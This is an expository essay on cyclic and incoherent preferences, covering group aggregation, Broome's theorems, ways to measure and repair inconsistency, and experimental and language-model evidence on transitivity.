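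One person's criteria, or possible states of the world, can also play the role of voters. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicted circular preferences in individuals who judge options by many criteria, as the coffee drinker does with health and taste. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) derives a cycle for a single agent by treating three equally likely states of the world as voters.

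Voters can produce a cycle even if they agree about what is good and differ only in their probabilities. Three doctors might all care only about whether a patient recovers. If the first ranks the treatments a, b, c from most to least likely to work, the second ranks them b, c, a, and the third ranks them c, a, b, a majority vote gives the same cycle.

### Averaging holds but impartiality fails

Suppose the committee prefers A to B when more members prefer A to B than B to A, and is indifferent when the numbers are equal. These preferences satisfy averaging whenever A and B are mutually exclusive.

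1. A member who prefers A to B also prefers A to "A or B", and "A or B" to B, because her own preferences satisfy averaging.
2. For the same reason, a member who prefers B to A has both of these preferences reversed, and a member who is indifferent between A and B is indifferent among all three propositions.
3. Every member therefore votes the same way on A against "A or B", on "A or B" against B, and on A against B. All three votes have the same result.

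The proof doesn't use the members' probabilities, so they can disagree about how likely A and B are. They will then disagree about how far "A or B" is from A in desirability, but a vote counts only which of the two each member prefers.

Continuity holds as long as more than half the members back each preference, but it can fail when some are indifferent. Suppose member 1 prefers B to A and the other two are indifferent between them. If we add to A a small part of something the other two like, they will vote for the enlarged proposition over B, however small the addition.

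Impartiality can fail even if the members agree about all probabilities. Nobody seems to have published an example for majority voting, but we can construct one with the same committee. Suppose all three members assign probability 1/3 to each of a, b and c, and each proposition is divisible as before.

- A is a part of a with probability 0.05.
- B combines other parts of a, b and c, with probability 0.05 each.
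- C is another part of b, with probability 0.15.
- D is a third of C.

| Desirability | A | B | A or C | B or C | A or D | B or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The committee is indifferent between A and B, because one member prefers A, one prefers B, and the third is indifferent. It prefers A to C, so C can serve as the third proposition in the test for equal probability. The vote between "A or C" and "B or C" is also a tie, so A and B pass the test. But "B or D" beats "A or D" by two votes to one, so A and B fail the test when D is the third proposition. In fact, all the members think B is three times as likely as A.

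When members disagree about probabilities, the test can fail even if they are all indifferent between A and B. Suppose member 1 thinks B is more likely than A, member 2 thinks the reverse, and member 3 thinks they are equally likely. If everyone likes C better than A and B, member 1 prefers "A or C" and member 2 prefers "B or C", because the option each thinks less likely dilutes C less. If the differences in desirability are the same size, even adding up the members' desirabilities would give a tie. Now suppose member 1 likes D and member 2 dislikes it. Both prefer "A or D" to "B or D", member 1 because A dilutes D less and member 2 because A dilutes D more.

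The coffee drinker has the same cycle over a, b and c, but her preferences satisfy impartiality, and she ranks "A or D" above "B or D". The committee also lacks her odd indifference between the necessary proposition T and everything else. It would rather learn "b or half of a" than learn nothing, because members 1 and 2 give that proposition a desirability of 7/3 and T only 2. The earlier result about cycles and impartiality doesn't cover the committee, because it assumed that margins add up, which isn't true of majorities.

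### Broome's theorems

In his work on combining preferences, which came up in the LessWrong exchange, Broome assumes that the group's preferences are coherent, and therefore transitive, so the work doesn't supply a theory of cyclic preferences. He shows that a group can rarely have coherent preferences if it also respects unanimity.

Economists call respect for unanimity the Pareto condition. It has two parts. If all members are indifferent between A and B, the group is too. If all members rank A at least as high as B and at least one prefers A, the group prefers A. Majority voting meets this condition.

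In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if individual and group preferences are all coherent and the group respects unanimity, the group's utility is a sum of its members' utilities. He assumed that everyone knows the probabilities. *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* (Bradley 2022) states that similar results hold in many other frameworks, including Savage's.

In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, we can set the desirability of T to zero for everyone. Broome first proves that, for some positive weights eᵢ,

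V_group(A) = Σ eᵢVᵢ(A),

where V is again probability times desirability. This requires only that each member cares about some proposition which all the others rank level with T. If everyone, including the group, has the same probabilities, we can divide by them, and the group's desirability is then a weighted sum of the members' desirabilities.

The group must at least agree with its members about the probabilities of neutral propositions, those that everyone ranks level with T. Suppose N is neutral, and member 1 gives it a probability of 0.3 while the group gives it 0.2. In an atomless algebra there is also a neutral proposition M to which everyone gives 0.2. Let K be a proposition that only member 1 cares about, and suppose the three exclude one another. (If they overlap, we can use small parts of them instead.)

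The other members are indifferent between "K or N" and "K or M", since they care about none of the three. The group is indifferent too, because it thinks N and M are equally likely. But member 1 is not indifferent, because she thinks N dilutes K more than M does. The group therefore ignores a preference that nobody opposes, which violates unanimity.

To extend the agreement to all propositions, Broome needs two much stronger assumptions. For every member and every proposition, there must be another proposition that that member finds equally good and everyone else finds neutral. Everyone's desirabilities must also be unbounded above and below. Under these assumptions, a coherent group can respect unanimity only if all its members have the same probabilities, and the group's desirability is then a sum of theirs.

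One of Broome's counterexamples shows what can happen when desirabilities are bounded. Two people agree that four exclusive propositions are equally likely.

| | Probability (both people) | des₁ | des₂ | Probability (group) | des (group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1 |
| X | 1/4 | −1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Y | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Z | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 |

The group is coherent and respects unanimity, yet it treats Z as three times as likely as X. It gives "W or X" a desirability of −2/3 and "Y or Z" a desirability of 2/5. Broome proves that no transformation allowed by Bolker's theorem can turn the group's desirability into a sum of the two people's desirabilities.

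Broome thinks his own assumptions are implausible. The first requires something that one person ranks as low as nearly everyone ranks a nuclear war, but to which everyone else is indifferent. It would also be a large coincidence if everybody's preferences were unbounded. He had expected the looser utilities of Jeffrey–Bolker theory to make it easier to find a sum, but found that they made it harder. He is more confident in a version about what is good for people, where he thinks a single set of probabilities applies to everyone.

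### When beliefs differ

Two friends can hire a boat or go to a museum. One likes sailing and gives wind a probability of 0.9 if they hire the boat, while the other likes fishing and gives calm weather a probability of 0.9.

| Desirability | Boat and wind | Boat and calm | Boat | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor | 10 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Angler | 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

If we rank propositions by the sum of the friends' desirabilities, the ranking is transitive but violates averaging. "Boat" has a higher sum than a boat trip in either kind of weather, because each friend expects to be the one who gains. Both friends prefer the boat to the museum, so a group that respects unanimity must too. To be coherent, the group must then rank a boat trip in at least one kind of weather above the museum, although one friend would gain 3 from the switch and the other would lose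 7.

It seems reasonable to disregard a unanimous preference that rests on contradictory beliefs. The *ex post* approach respects unanimity only about final outcomes and settles the group's probabilities separately. But Bolker's atomless algebra has no final outcomes, since any outcome can be described in more detail, and the group's choice can depend on how much detail we include. If we treat the boat trip as a final outcome, its average desirability is 9 and the group chooses it. If we divide the trip by weather, then average the friends' probabilities for the weather and their desirabilities for each kind of trip, the boat is worth 5 and the group chooses the museum. *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 2003) shows that a group may keep reversing its preference as its members add more detail.

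Another option is to respect unanimity only where beliefs nearly agree. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, apply the unanimity condition to sequences of acts for which everyone's probabilities get ever closer to each other. The group's utility is then still a sum of its members' utilities, and its beliefs are unconstrained. Dietrich (2021) assumes continuity and a minimal form of the Pareto condition, and proves that a group that must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule has to combine its members' values linearly and their probabilities geometrically, by multiplying powers of the probabilities and rescaling. These methods keep the group coherent by overruling some unanimous preferences.

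### One agent as a committee

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* models an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. For example, an agent might prefer pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and pizza with both to either, but refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom or vice versa. Two subagents produce this behaviour if one cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options, if we count an agent as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

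Swaps that any subagent can veto cannot form a cycle, because each one makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. Under majority rule, each swap around the cycle of a, b and c makes a different member worse off. Unanimity gives transitive preferences with gaps, while majority voting gives complete preferences that may be cyclic. One reader of the post objected that its conclusion depended entirely on the unanimity rule. This is right, so an agent made of subagents may have either kind of preference, depending on how the subagents settle their disagreements.

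Wentworth claimed that a committee whose members have vetoes need not waste anything. He later withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, which describes two people, John and David, sharing a pizza.

| Utility | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The post argues that subagents have a reason to keep signing such contracts until their joint preferences are those of a single utility maximiser.

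The post concedes that this assumes the subagents agree on which offers are likely. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though they might be able to use bets or insurance instead.

Broome's theorem suggests a more general difficulty. Jeffrey asked only that an agent's preferences could be completed coherently. For a committee that respects unanimity, a coherent completion is what Broome calls coherent group preferences, and under Broome's assumptions none exists if the subagents have different probabilities. One always exists if the committee has to follow unanimous preferences only when every subagent strictly prefers the change, because it can then adopt the preferences of any one subagent. But it would have to ignore what the others want whenever that subagent is indifferent.

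## Measuring and repairing inconsistent preferences

An agent whose preferences have no coherent completion must give some of them up to become coherent. How much she must give up depends on how incoherent she is, and there are several ways to measure incoherence.

### The part that circulates

Suppose an agent prefers a to b by a margin of 4, b to c by 1, and c to a by 1. If these margins were differences between utilities, they would add up to zero around the loop, but they add up to 6. Subtracting 2 from each margin removes the cycle.

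| | Margin | Circulating part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| b over c | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c over a | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The remainder comes from a utility function, with utilities of 1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for c. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, show how to split any set of margins this way, using a Hodge decomposition. The method finds the utilities whose differences fit the margins with the smallest sum of squared errors. If the agent has compared every pair, each option's utility is its average margin over all the options, counting its margin over itself as zero. For b this is (−4 + 0 + 1)/3 = −1.

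The squares of the two parts add up to the same total as the squares of the original margins. Here that total is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. The circulating part accounts for 12 and the utilities for 6, so the margins are two-thirds cyclic. The coffee drinker's original margins were all 1, which makes them entirely cyclic.

The same idea appears in vector fields, which assign an arrow to every point in a space. A field is conservative if its arrows are the slopes of some landscape. Someone who walks round a closed path on a hillside climbs as far as she descends. A whirlpool is not conservative, because a swimmer who circles with the current gets a push all the way round. Utility corresponds to height, and a cycle of preferences to the whirlpool. niplav describes an online proposal by Aird and Shovelain to represent preferences as a vector field. Each point is a state with some amount of wealth and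 security, and the arrow there shows the change the person would like.

Checking options three at a time can miss a loop. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to a, each by 1, and has compared no other pairs. No three of these options form a loop, but the margins around the full loop add up to 4. Jiang and colleagues therefore split the circulating part into two components, one made up of three-way loops and one that appears only in longer loops. The second component is zero if the agent has compared every pair, as the completeness axiom requires.

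They suggest that three-way loops mostly affect options of similar rank. A group of gourmets might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still agree that anything in the second set is better than anything in the first.

Margins can have a circulating part even if the preferences are transitive. The agent with the Allais preferences, whom we described with weighted utility, prefers $2,400 to nothing by 2 and $2,500 to $2,400 by 0.05, but she prefers $2,500 to nothing by 2.1 instead of the sum, 2.05. Her preferences contain no cycle, but no utilities fit these margins. For lotteries, then, the decomposition measures distance from expected utility theory, including violations of independence. Only about 0.01 per cent of her squared margins circulate, but a small error is enough to reverse her choice between two lotteries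 of nearly equal value.

The percentage also depends on which options we include. If we add a fourth option, d, to the first example, and the agent prefers each of the others to it by 10, the cyclic share falls from two-thirds to about 4 per cent, although her preferences among a, b and c are unchanged.

### What a trader could take

If each margin is the most in dollars that the agent would pay for that swap, a trader can charge her nearly $6 for going once round the loop. All of his profit comes from the circulating part, which contributes $2 per swap.

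Jiang and colleagues make the same connection with currency markets. Suppose one crown buys two marks, one mark buys three francs, and five francs buy one crown. A trader can then turn one crown into two marks, then six francs, then 1.2 crowns. The logarithms of exchange rates add up as preference margins do, and a loop whose logarithms don't sum to zero is an opportunity for profit.

People rarely state the highest price they would pay, so Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, work from what people buy and the prices they face. Suppose bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and a shopper buys four loaves and one cheese for $9 when one loaf and four cheeses would have cost $6. The next month the prices are swapped, and she buys one loaf and four cheeses for $9 when her first basket would have cost $6. Each month she could afford both baskets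 but chose the one she rejected in the other month.

A trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs $6 and sell it to her in the month when she pays $9. He would make $6 out of the $18 she spends, so her money pump index is one third. In general, if she buys basket xₖ at prices pₖ and the purchases form a loop of n baskets,

index = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where xₙ₊₁ is the first basket again. The trader is imaginary, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether real ones exploit anybody.

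Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their money pump index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households in an American city, grouped into 26 four-week periods. At least 396 violated the usual consistency axiom for such data, and all but one of those had a loop of only two baskets. But the average index was about 6 per cent of food spending, or roughly $12.80 a month. Older, poorer and less educated households had higher indices.

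Echenique and colleagues then asked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations, since the data did not fully capture coupon discounts. They could not reject this explanation for any household. The test is lenient by design, however, because it uses an upper limit on what price errors could produce. In a simulation where households divided their spending at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the axiom. Echenique and colleagues attribute this result to the benchmark, since random shopping can look very rational. If they are right, we learn little about how irrational a household is by counting its violations, which is a good reason to measure their size.

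A household's tastes may also have changed from one month to the next. Echenique and colleagues looked for seasonal changes in ice-cream purchases and found no sign that these raised the index, but this rules out only one kind of change.

The index is hard to compute for large datasets. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops, and Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four baskets. In a comment published under the same main title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that computing a household's mean or median index is a hard problem in general.

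Sydney Afriat's older index measures how much wasted spending we would have to tolerate for the violation to disappear. This depends on the purchase in the loop where the alternative would have saved the smallest share of spending, while the money pump index adds up the savings across all the purchases. In the bread and cheese example, both indices equal one third. But Echenique and colleagues construct a loop of three purchases in which two of the chosen baskets cost exactly as much as their alternatives and the third costs far more. The slightest tolerance breaks that loop, yet the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

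The amount a trader can extract can be interpreted in more than one way. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump and shows that each corresponds to a different notion of utility maximisation.

### Reversals and sure losses

If we know only which of two options an agent prefers, and not by how much, we can count the fewest preferences she would have to reverse to remove every cycle. For the coffee drinker this number is one. A related measure, which Apesteguia and Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* credits to Houtman and Maks, is based on the largest part of the data that is consistent with maximisation. If we know the margins, we can find the smallest total margin she would have to reverse, which resembles Afriat's emphasis on the weakest link.

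These measures can rank the same agents differently.

| | Margins 4, 1, 1 | Margins 2, 2, 2 | Margins 4, 1, 1 and the bad option d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic share of squared margins | 67% | 100% | 4% |
| Payments for one trip round the loop | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Fewest reversals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest total margin to reverse | 1 | 2 | 1 |

By two of these measures, the agent with equal margins is more inconsistent than the agent with margins of 4, 1 and 1, and by the others they are equally inconsistent. The payments matter to a trader, while the cyclic share matters to someone who wants to know whether a utility function would describe the agent well.

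Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, start from the prices at which someone will bet. Suppose a bookie will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if A is true, and the same for one that pays $1 if A is false. If he buys both, he pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so he is sure to lose 20 cents. The loss grows with the size of the bets, so we have to divide it by some measure of their size. Dividing by the sum of the two stakes gives a rate of incoherence of 0.1, while dividing by the larger stake gives 0.2. Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing by the most that one side or the other could lose on each bet, and they don't settle on a single measure.

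The choice of divisor also affects comparisons between people. If the bookie makes the same mistake about an unrelated proposition B, the rate stays at 0.1 when we divide by the sum of the stakes, because the total loss and the sum both double. The rate rises to 0.4 when we divide by the largest stake.

These measures concern probabilities, but Schervish and colleagues also apply them to preferences. A statistician who always tests hypotheses at the 5 per cent level, however precise the data, prefers that level to 10 per cent in one experiment and to 1 per cent in a less precise one. In their example, these preferences amount to buying a bet on the hypothesis for about 72 cents and selling it for about 70. The calculation works because the statistician's possible losses are already expressed as numbers. To do the same for cups of coffee, we would need to know what the drinker would pay for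 each swap. If we treat each swap in the example with margins of 4, 1 and 1 as a bet of size one, her sure loss is $6. Dividing by the three swaps gives $2, which is again the circulating part.

### Two repairs that disagree

Repairing inconsistent preferences means choosing coherent ones to replace them. niplav compares two methods. One makes as few changes as possible to the agent's pairwise preferences, and the other ranks options by the utilities from the Hodge decomposition. For a cycle with margins of 4, 1 and 1, the two methods give different rankings.

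| New ranking | Preferences reversed | Total margin reversed |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c over a | 1 |
| c, a, b | b over c | 1 |
| b, c, a | a over b | 4 |
| a, c, b (Hodge) | b over c, and c over a | 2 |

The first three rankings each reverse one preference, so the fewest-changes method permits them all. The Hodge ranking reverses two, because in a loop of three it reverses every preference whose margin is below the average. Here b comes last because its heavy defeat by a outweighs its narrow win over c.

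Counting changes makes sense if the agent has no idea how strong her preferences are. If she has some idea, it seems wrong to treat a large margin like a small one. But the Hodge method can give margins too much weight. Suppose she prefers a to b by 10, and prefers both a and b to c by 1. Her preferences are already transitive, yet the method gives b a utility of −3 and c a utility of −2/3, which reverses her preference for b over c. She could have kept her ranking and become an expected-utility maximiser by changing only the margins. niplav's observation that the method leaves consistent preferences unchanged applies when all margins are equal, but not in this case.

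The fewest-changes method often leaves several rankings to choose from, and finding even one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast for every large set of options. The Hodge utilities are much quicker to compute, and they give a single ranking if we allow ties. If the margins were equal, the coffee drinker would become indifferent among all three cups.

niplav proves that preserving every consistent part of an agent's preferences in at least one repaired ranking can require exponentially many rankings. Each three-way loop has three consistent parts, each a single preference, and a ranking can preserve at most two of them. If an agent has n such loops stacked one above another, she needs at least (3/2)ⁿ rankings to cover every combination of one part from each loop.

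If the agent is a committee of subagents, the subagents may also have reason to misreport their preferences. In niplav's example, three subagents each score only two of the options.

| Scores | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Subagent 2 | – | 4 | 3 |
| Subagent 3 | 3 | – | 4 |

Averaging the reported differences and applying the Hodge method makes the committee indifferent. But if subagent 1 reports scores of 5, 3 and 1, the committee's utilities become 1, 0 and −1, and subagent 1's favourite ranks first.

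Preferences over lotteries are harder to repair. niplav found no method for arbitrary ones, and concludes that margins between outcomes are too limited to describe even the Allais preferences. That is true if a lottery's value has to be an expected utility, but Fishburn's formula, which averages margins over pairs of outcomes, does describe them. The Hodge utilities can repair preferences that fit this formula. Rescaled so that nothing has utility 0 and $2,500 has utility 1, they give $2,400 a utility of 0.968. The repaired agent values the first gamble at 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.968 = 0.9689, so she now prefers it to $2,400 for certain. In the modified choice, she still prefers the 33 per cent chance of $2,500.

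An agent may need to repair her preferences because her concepts have changed. niplav imagines someone who ranks land animals above air animals and air animals above water animals, and then learns to classify them as mammals, birds, fish and insects. Her old preferences carry over in proportion to how much the categories overlap, and the result may need repairing. If her concepts change twice, repairing her preferences after each change can produce a different result from repairing them once at the end. The preferences of an agent who makes herself coherent as she learns may therefore depend on when she makes the repairs.

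### Repairing preferences between propositions

Repairing preferences over propositions takes more than putting a, b and c in order. Suppose we repair the coffee drinker's preferences by reversing c ≻ a, which leaves a ≻ b ≻ c. She had ranked "a or c" above a and below c. Averaging now requires the opposite, so we also have to reverse those two preferences and the corresponding ones for every part of a and every part of c. In an atomless algebra this means infinitely many reversals, and the fewest-changes method no longer gives an answer.

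We also need to know where "a or c" ranks against b. The coffee drinker was indifferent between them. If the new desirabilities of a, b and c are 1, 0 and −1, she can stay indifferent only if a and c are equally probable. If they are 3, 0 and −1, c must be three times as probable as a. These two sets of desirabilities require different probabilities, so we can't choose the desirabilities without considering her probabilities.

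No published method seems to deal with this. niplav mentions the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms only as a possible source of ideas for further research. But if the agent's margins add over exclusive propositions, we can adapt the Hodge decomposition. Choose any positive probabilities P, divide Φ(A,B) by P(A)P(B) to get the margins between basic propositions, and look for the desirabilities that fit them best, weighting each pair by the product of its probabilities. If we set the desirability of the necessary proposition T to zero, the solution is

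des(A) = Φ(A,T) / P(A).

Φ(A,T) is additive over mutually exclusive propositions, as probability times desirability should be, so every disjunction gets the right desirability. The repair also preserves every preference between a proposition and its negation, because Φ(A, not A) = Φ(A,T). The coffee drinker had no such preferences, so the repair makes her indifferent between all propositions, whichever probabilities we choose.

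The choice matters for other agents. Suppose that exactly one of a, b and c must be true, and that Φ(a,b) = 2, Φ(b,c) = 4 and Φ(c,a) = 1. Then Φ(a,T) = 2 − 1 = 1, and similarly Φ(b,T) = 2 and Φ(c,T) = −3.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first repair | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Desirability, first repair | 3 | 6 | −9 |
| Probability, second repair | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Desirability, second repair | 10 | 3.33 | −10 |

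Both repairs start from the same preferences, but b comes first in one and a in the other. To choose between them, we would need another source of information about her beliefs, such as Joyce's confidence ranking.

The same problem affects any measure of her incoherence that uses this decomposition. Her margins are 78 per cent cyclic with the first set of probabilities and 75 per cent cyclic with the second. Choosing the probabilities that make her look least incoherent would assign her beliefs that suit her preferences, whatever her evidence.

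## Evidence of cycles, and what a descriptive theory needs

Ways of measuring and repairing cycles matter more if some agents really have them. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles in people's choices between gambles like these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
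| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning chooses the larger prize from any two neighbouring gambles, so she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the chances of winning in A and E differ too much to ignore, so she may prefer E to A. To describe such people, Tversky added up a separate margin for each attribute, much as we did with the coffee drinker's health and taste.

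Tversky reported cycles, but *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) describes a long dispute about how to interpret results like his. People who face the same choice twice often choose differently, so researchers offer each choice many times and measure p(a,b), the proportion of times someone chooses a over b. The usual test, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are at least 1/2, so is p(a,c). Tversky's participants violated this condition, but Iverson and Falmagne argued in 1985 that transitive preferences and random errors could explain his data.

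Someone can violate the condition even without making errors. Suppose her ranking varies with her mood, and she ranks the options a, b, c a third of the time, b, c, a a third of the time, and c, a, b the rest of the time. She then chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form the same cycle as the committee's, although her ranking is transitive whenever she chooses.

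Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober therefore proposed a different test, which requires that

p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2,

and the same for the loop in the other direction. A ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in the sum, so no mixture of rankings can bring it above 2. In 2011 they found most of the data they examined compatible with transitive preferences that vary from one choice to the next.

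This is weaker evidence against cycles than it may seem. Someone who has a cycle but follows each preference only 60 per cent of the time gets a sum of 1.8 and passes the test. People who have no cycle can also fail it. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person always prefers a to b to c, but chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time between a and b, 5 per cent between b and c, and 25 per cent between a and c. Her sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15.

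### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues learn more by using the time people take to choose, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In their model, each choice depends on the person's preference margin between a and b plus a random error that averages zero. She chooses a if the total is positive and b if it is negative, and she chooses faster the further the total is from zero.

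The errors need not be symmetric, so the option someone chooses more often may not be the one she prefers. Suppose that in 60 per cent of trials the total favours a by 1, and in the rest it favours b by 2. She usually chooses a, but the average total is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so she prefers b. We can infer this from her response times, because she chooses a slowly and b quickly.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore count a preference for a over b as established only if, for every time limit, she chooses a within the limit in at least as many trials as she chooses b. Since faster choices mean larger totals, totals of any given size or more then favour a at least as often as b. So the average total can't favour b, whatever the distribution of the errors.

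The method also handles changing moods. If someone has different utilities in different moods, her average margins are differences between average utilities, so they add up to zero around any loop. She can't have a strict preference at every step, provided that the strength of her preference affects her speed in the same way in every mood.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two experiments, one by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) and one by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010). Participants in both chose between gambles that each had a single prize. In the table, a loop is any series of options that returns to its start, whether or not the preferences around it form a cycle.

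| | 2015 experiment | 2010 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per participant | 960 | 200 |
| Repetitions of each choice | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Loops that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 21% | 15% |
| Loops where the method establishes every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that are cyclic | 19% | 14% |

Response times confirm about a fifth of the violations in the first experiment and two-fifths in the second. The other violations could be errors or real cycles. The cyclic share also varied widely between participants, from 2 to 40 per cent in the first experiment.

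The most common cycles involved a series of small trade-offs. For example, participants repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. This is the reverse of the pattern in Tversky's gambles, so ignoring small differences in probability can't be the whole explanation.

The method is exact only if we know the true choice frequencies and response times. Twelve or 20 repetitions give rough estimates, so some of the confirmed cycles may be due to chance. Speed may also reflect something other than strength of preference. If prizes are easier to read than probabilities, a participant might quickly choose the larger prize without strongly preferring it. Even so, the method gives better evidence of real cycles than choice frequencies alone could.

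### Language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt described two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked which state the model would prefer. This is close to Jeffrey's idea of preferring one piece of news to another.

Mazeika and colleagues then sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often each model's choices formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable and was below 1 per cent for the largest. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. But many of the outcomes differ greatly in importance, which makes cycles unlikely, whereas Tversky chose gambles that were hard to tell apart.

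In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles and some similar ones to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They collected 60,000 choices and ran 600 statistical comparisons, testing both for weak stochastic transitivity and for mixtures of rankings. They found substantial evidence of a violation only 11 times, always in versions that Meta had fine-tuned for conversation or for following instructions.

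In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less order in moral judgements. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. Each prompt described two wrongs that violated different moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked which was worse. The seven principles made 21 pairs. They presented every pair to each model at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in total.

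In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer on every pair. The model also gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90 per cent in only 8 of these 36 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets matching a ranking and 6 meeting the stricter standard. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models' output, so the failures aren't due to small samples.

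These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Seven principles form 35 triples, and a single cyclic triple means that a model's choices fit no ranking. If each triple had an independent 1 per cent chance of being cyclic, about 30 per cent of the models' sets of choices would fit no ranking. Random choices would fit one only about once in 400 sets.

### Option order and averaging

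Some apparent cycles come from the order in which the prompt lists the options. Suppose a model always picks the option listed first. If the prompts list a before b, b before c, and c before a, its answers form a cycle even though it has no preference among the options. Averaging over both orders removes this cycle, because each option in a pair then wins half the time. Mazeika et al. and Song et al. both did this.

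But averaging can also hide inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders at each level of severity, and the ranking or the pattern of cycles changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's answers ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

When averaged over orders and levels of severity, the answers of four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers. Averaging can remove cycles, because cycles in opposite directions cancel out, but it can also create them, as combining the committee's votes did.

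In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.6 35B, about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Some of their tests kept wording and order fixed. Inconsistency remained in every case, so wording and order could not fully explain it.

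However, Chawla and colleagues measured inconsistency by a stricter condition. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. A model that chooses a over b and b over c 90 per cent of the time, but a over c only 80 per cent of the time, violates this condition even though its preferences are not cyclic. Some of the violations involved cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

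Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ranking with random noise could produce their results, because their condition assumes that noise affects every option in the same way. The model Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets each outcome have its own amount of noise. If the values of a and b hardly vary but the value of c varies a lot, a can beat b almost every time while beating c only slightly more than half the time. A single ranking can therefore violate the condition, though it can't produce a majority cycle.

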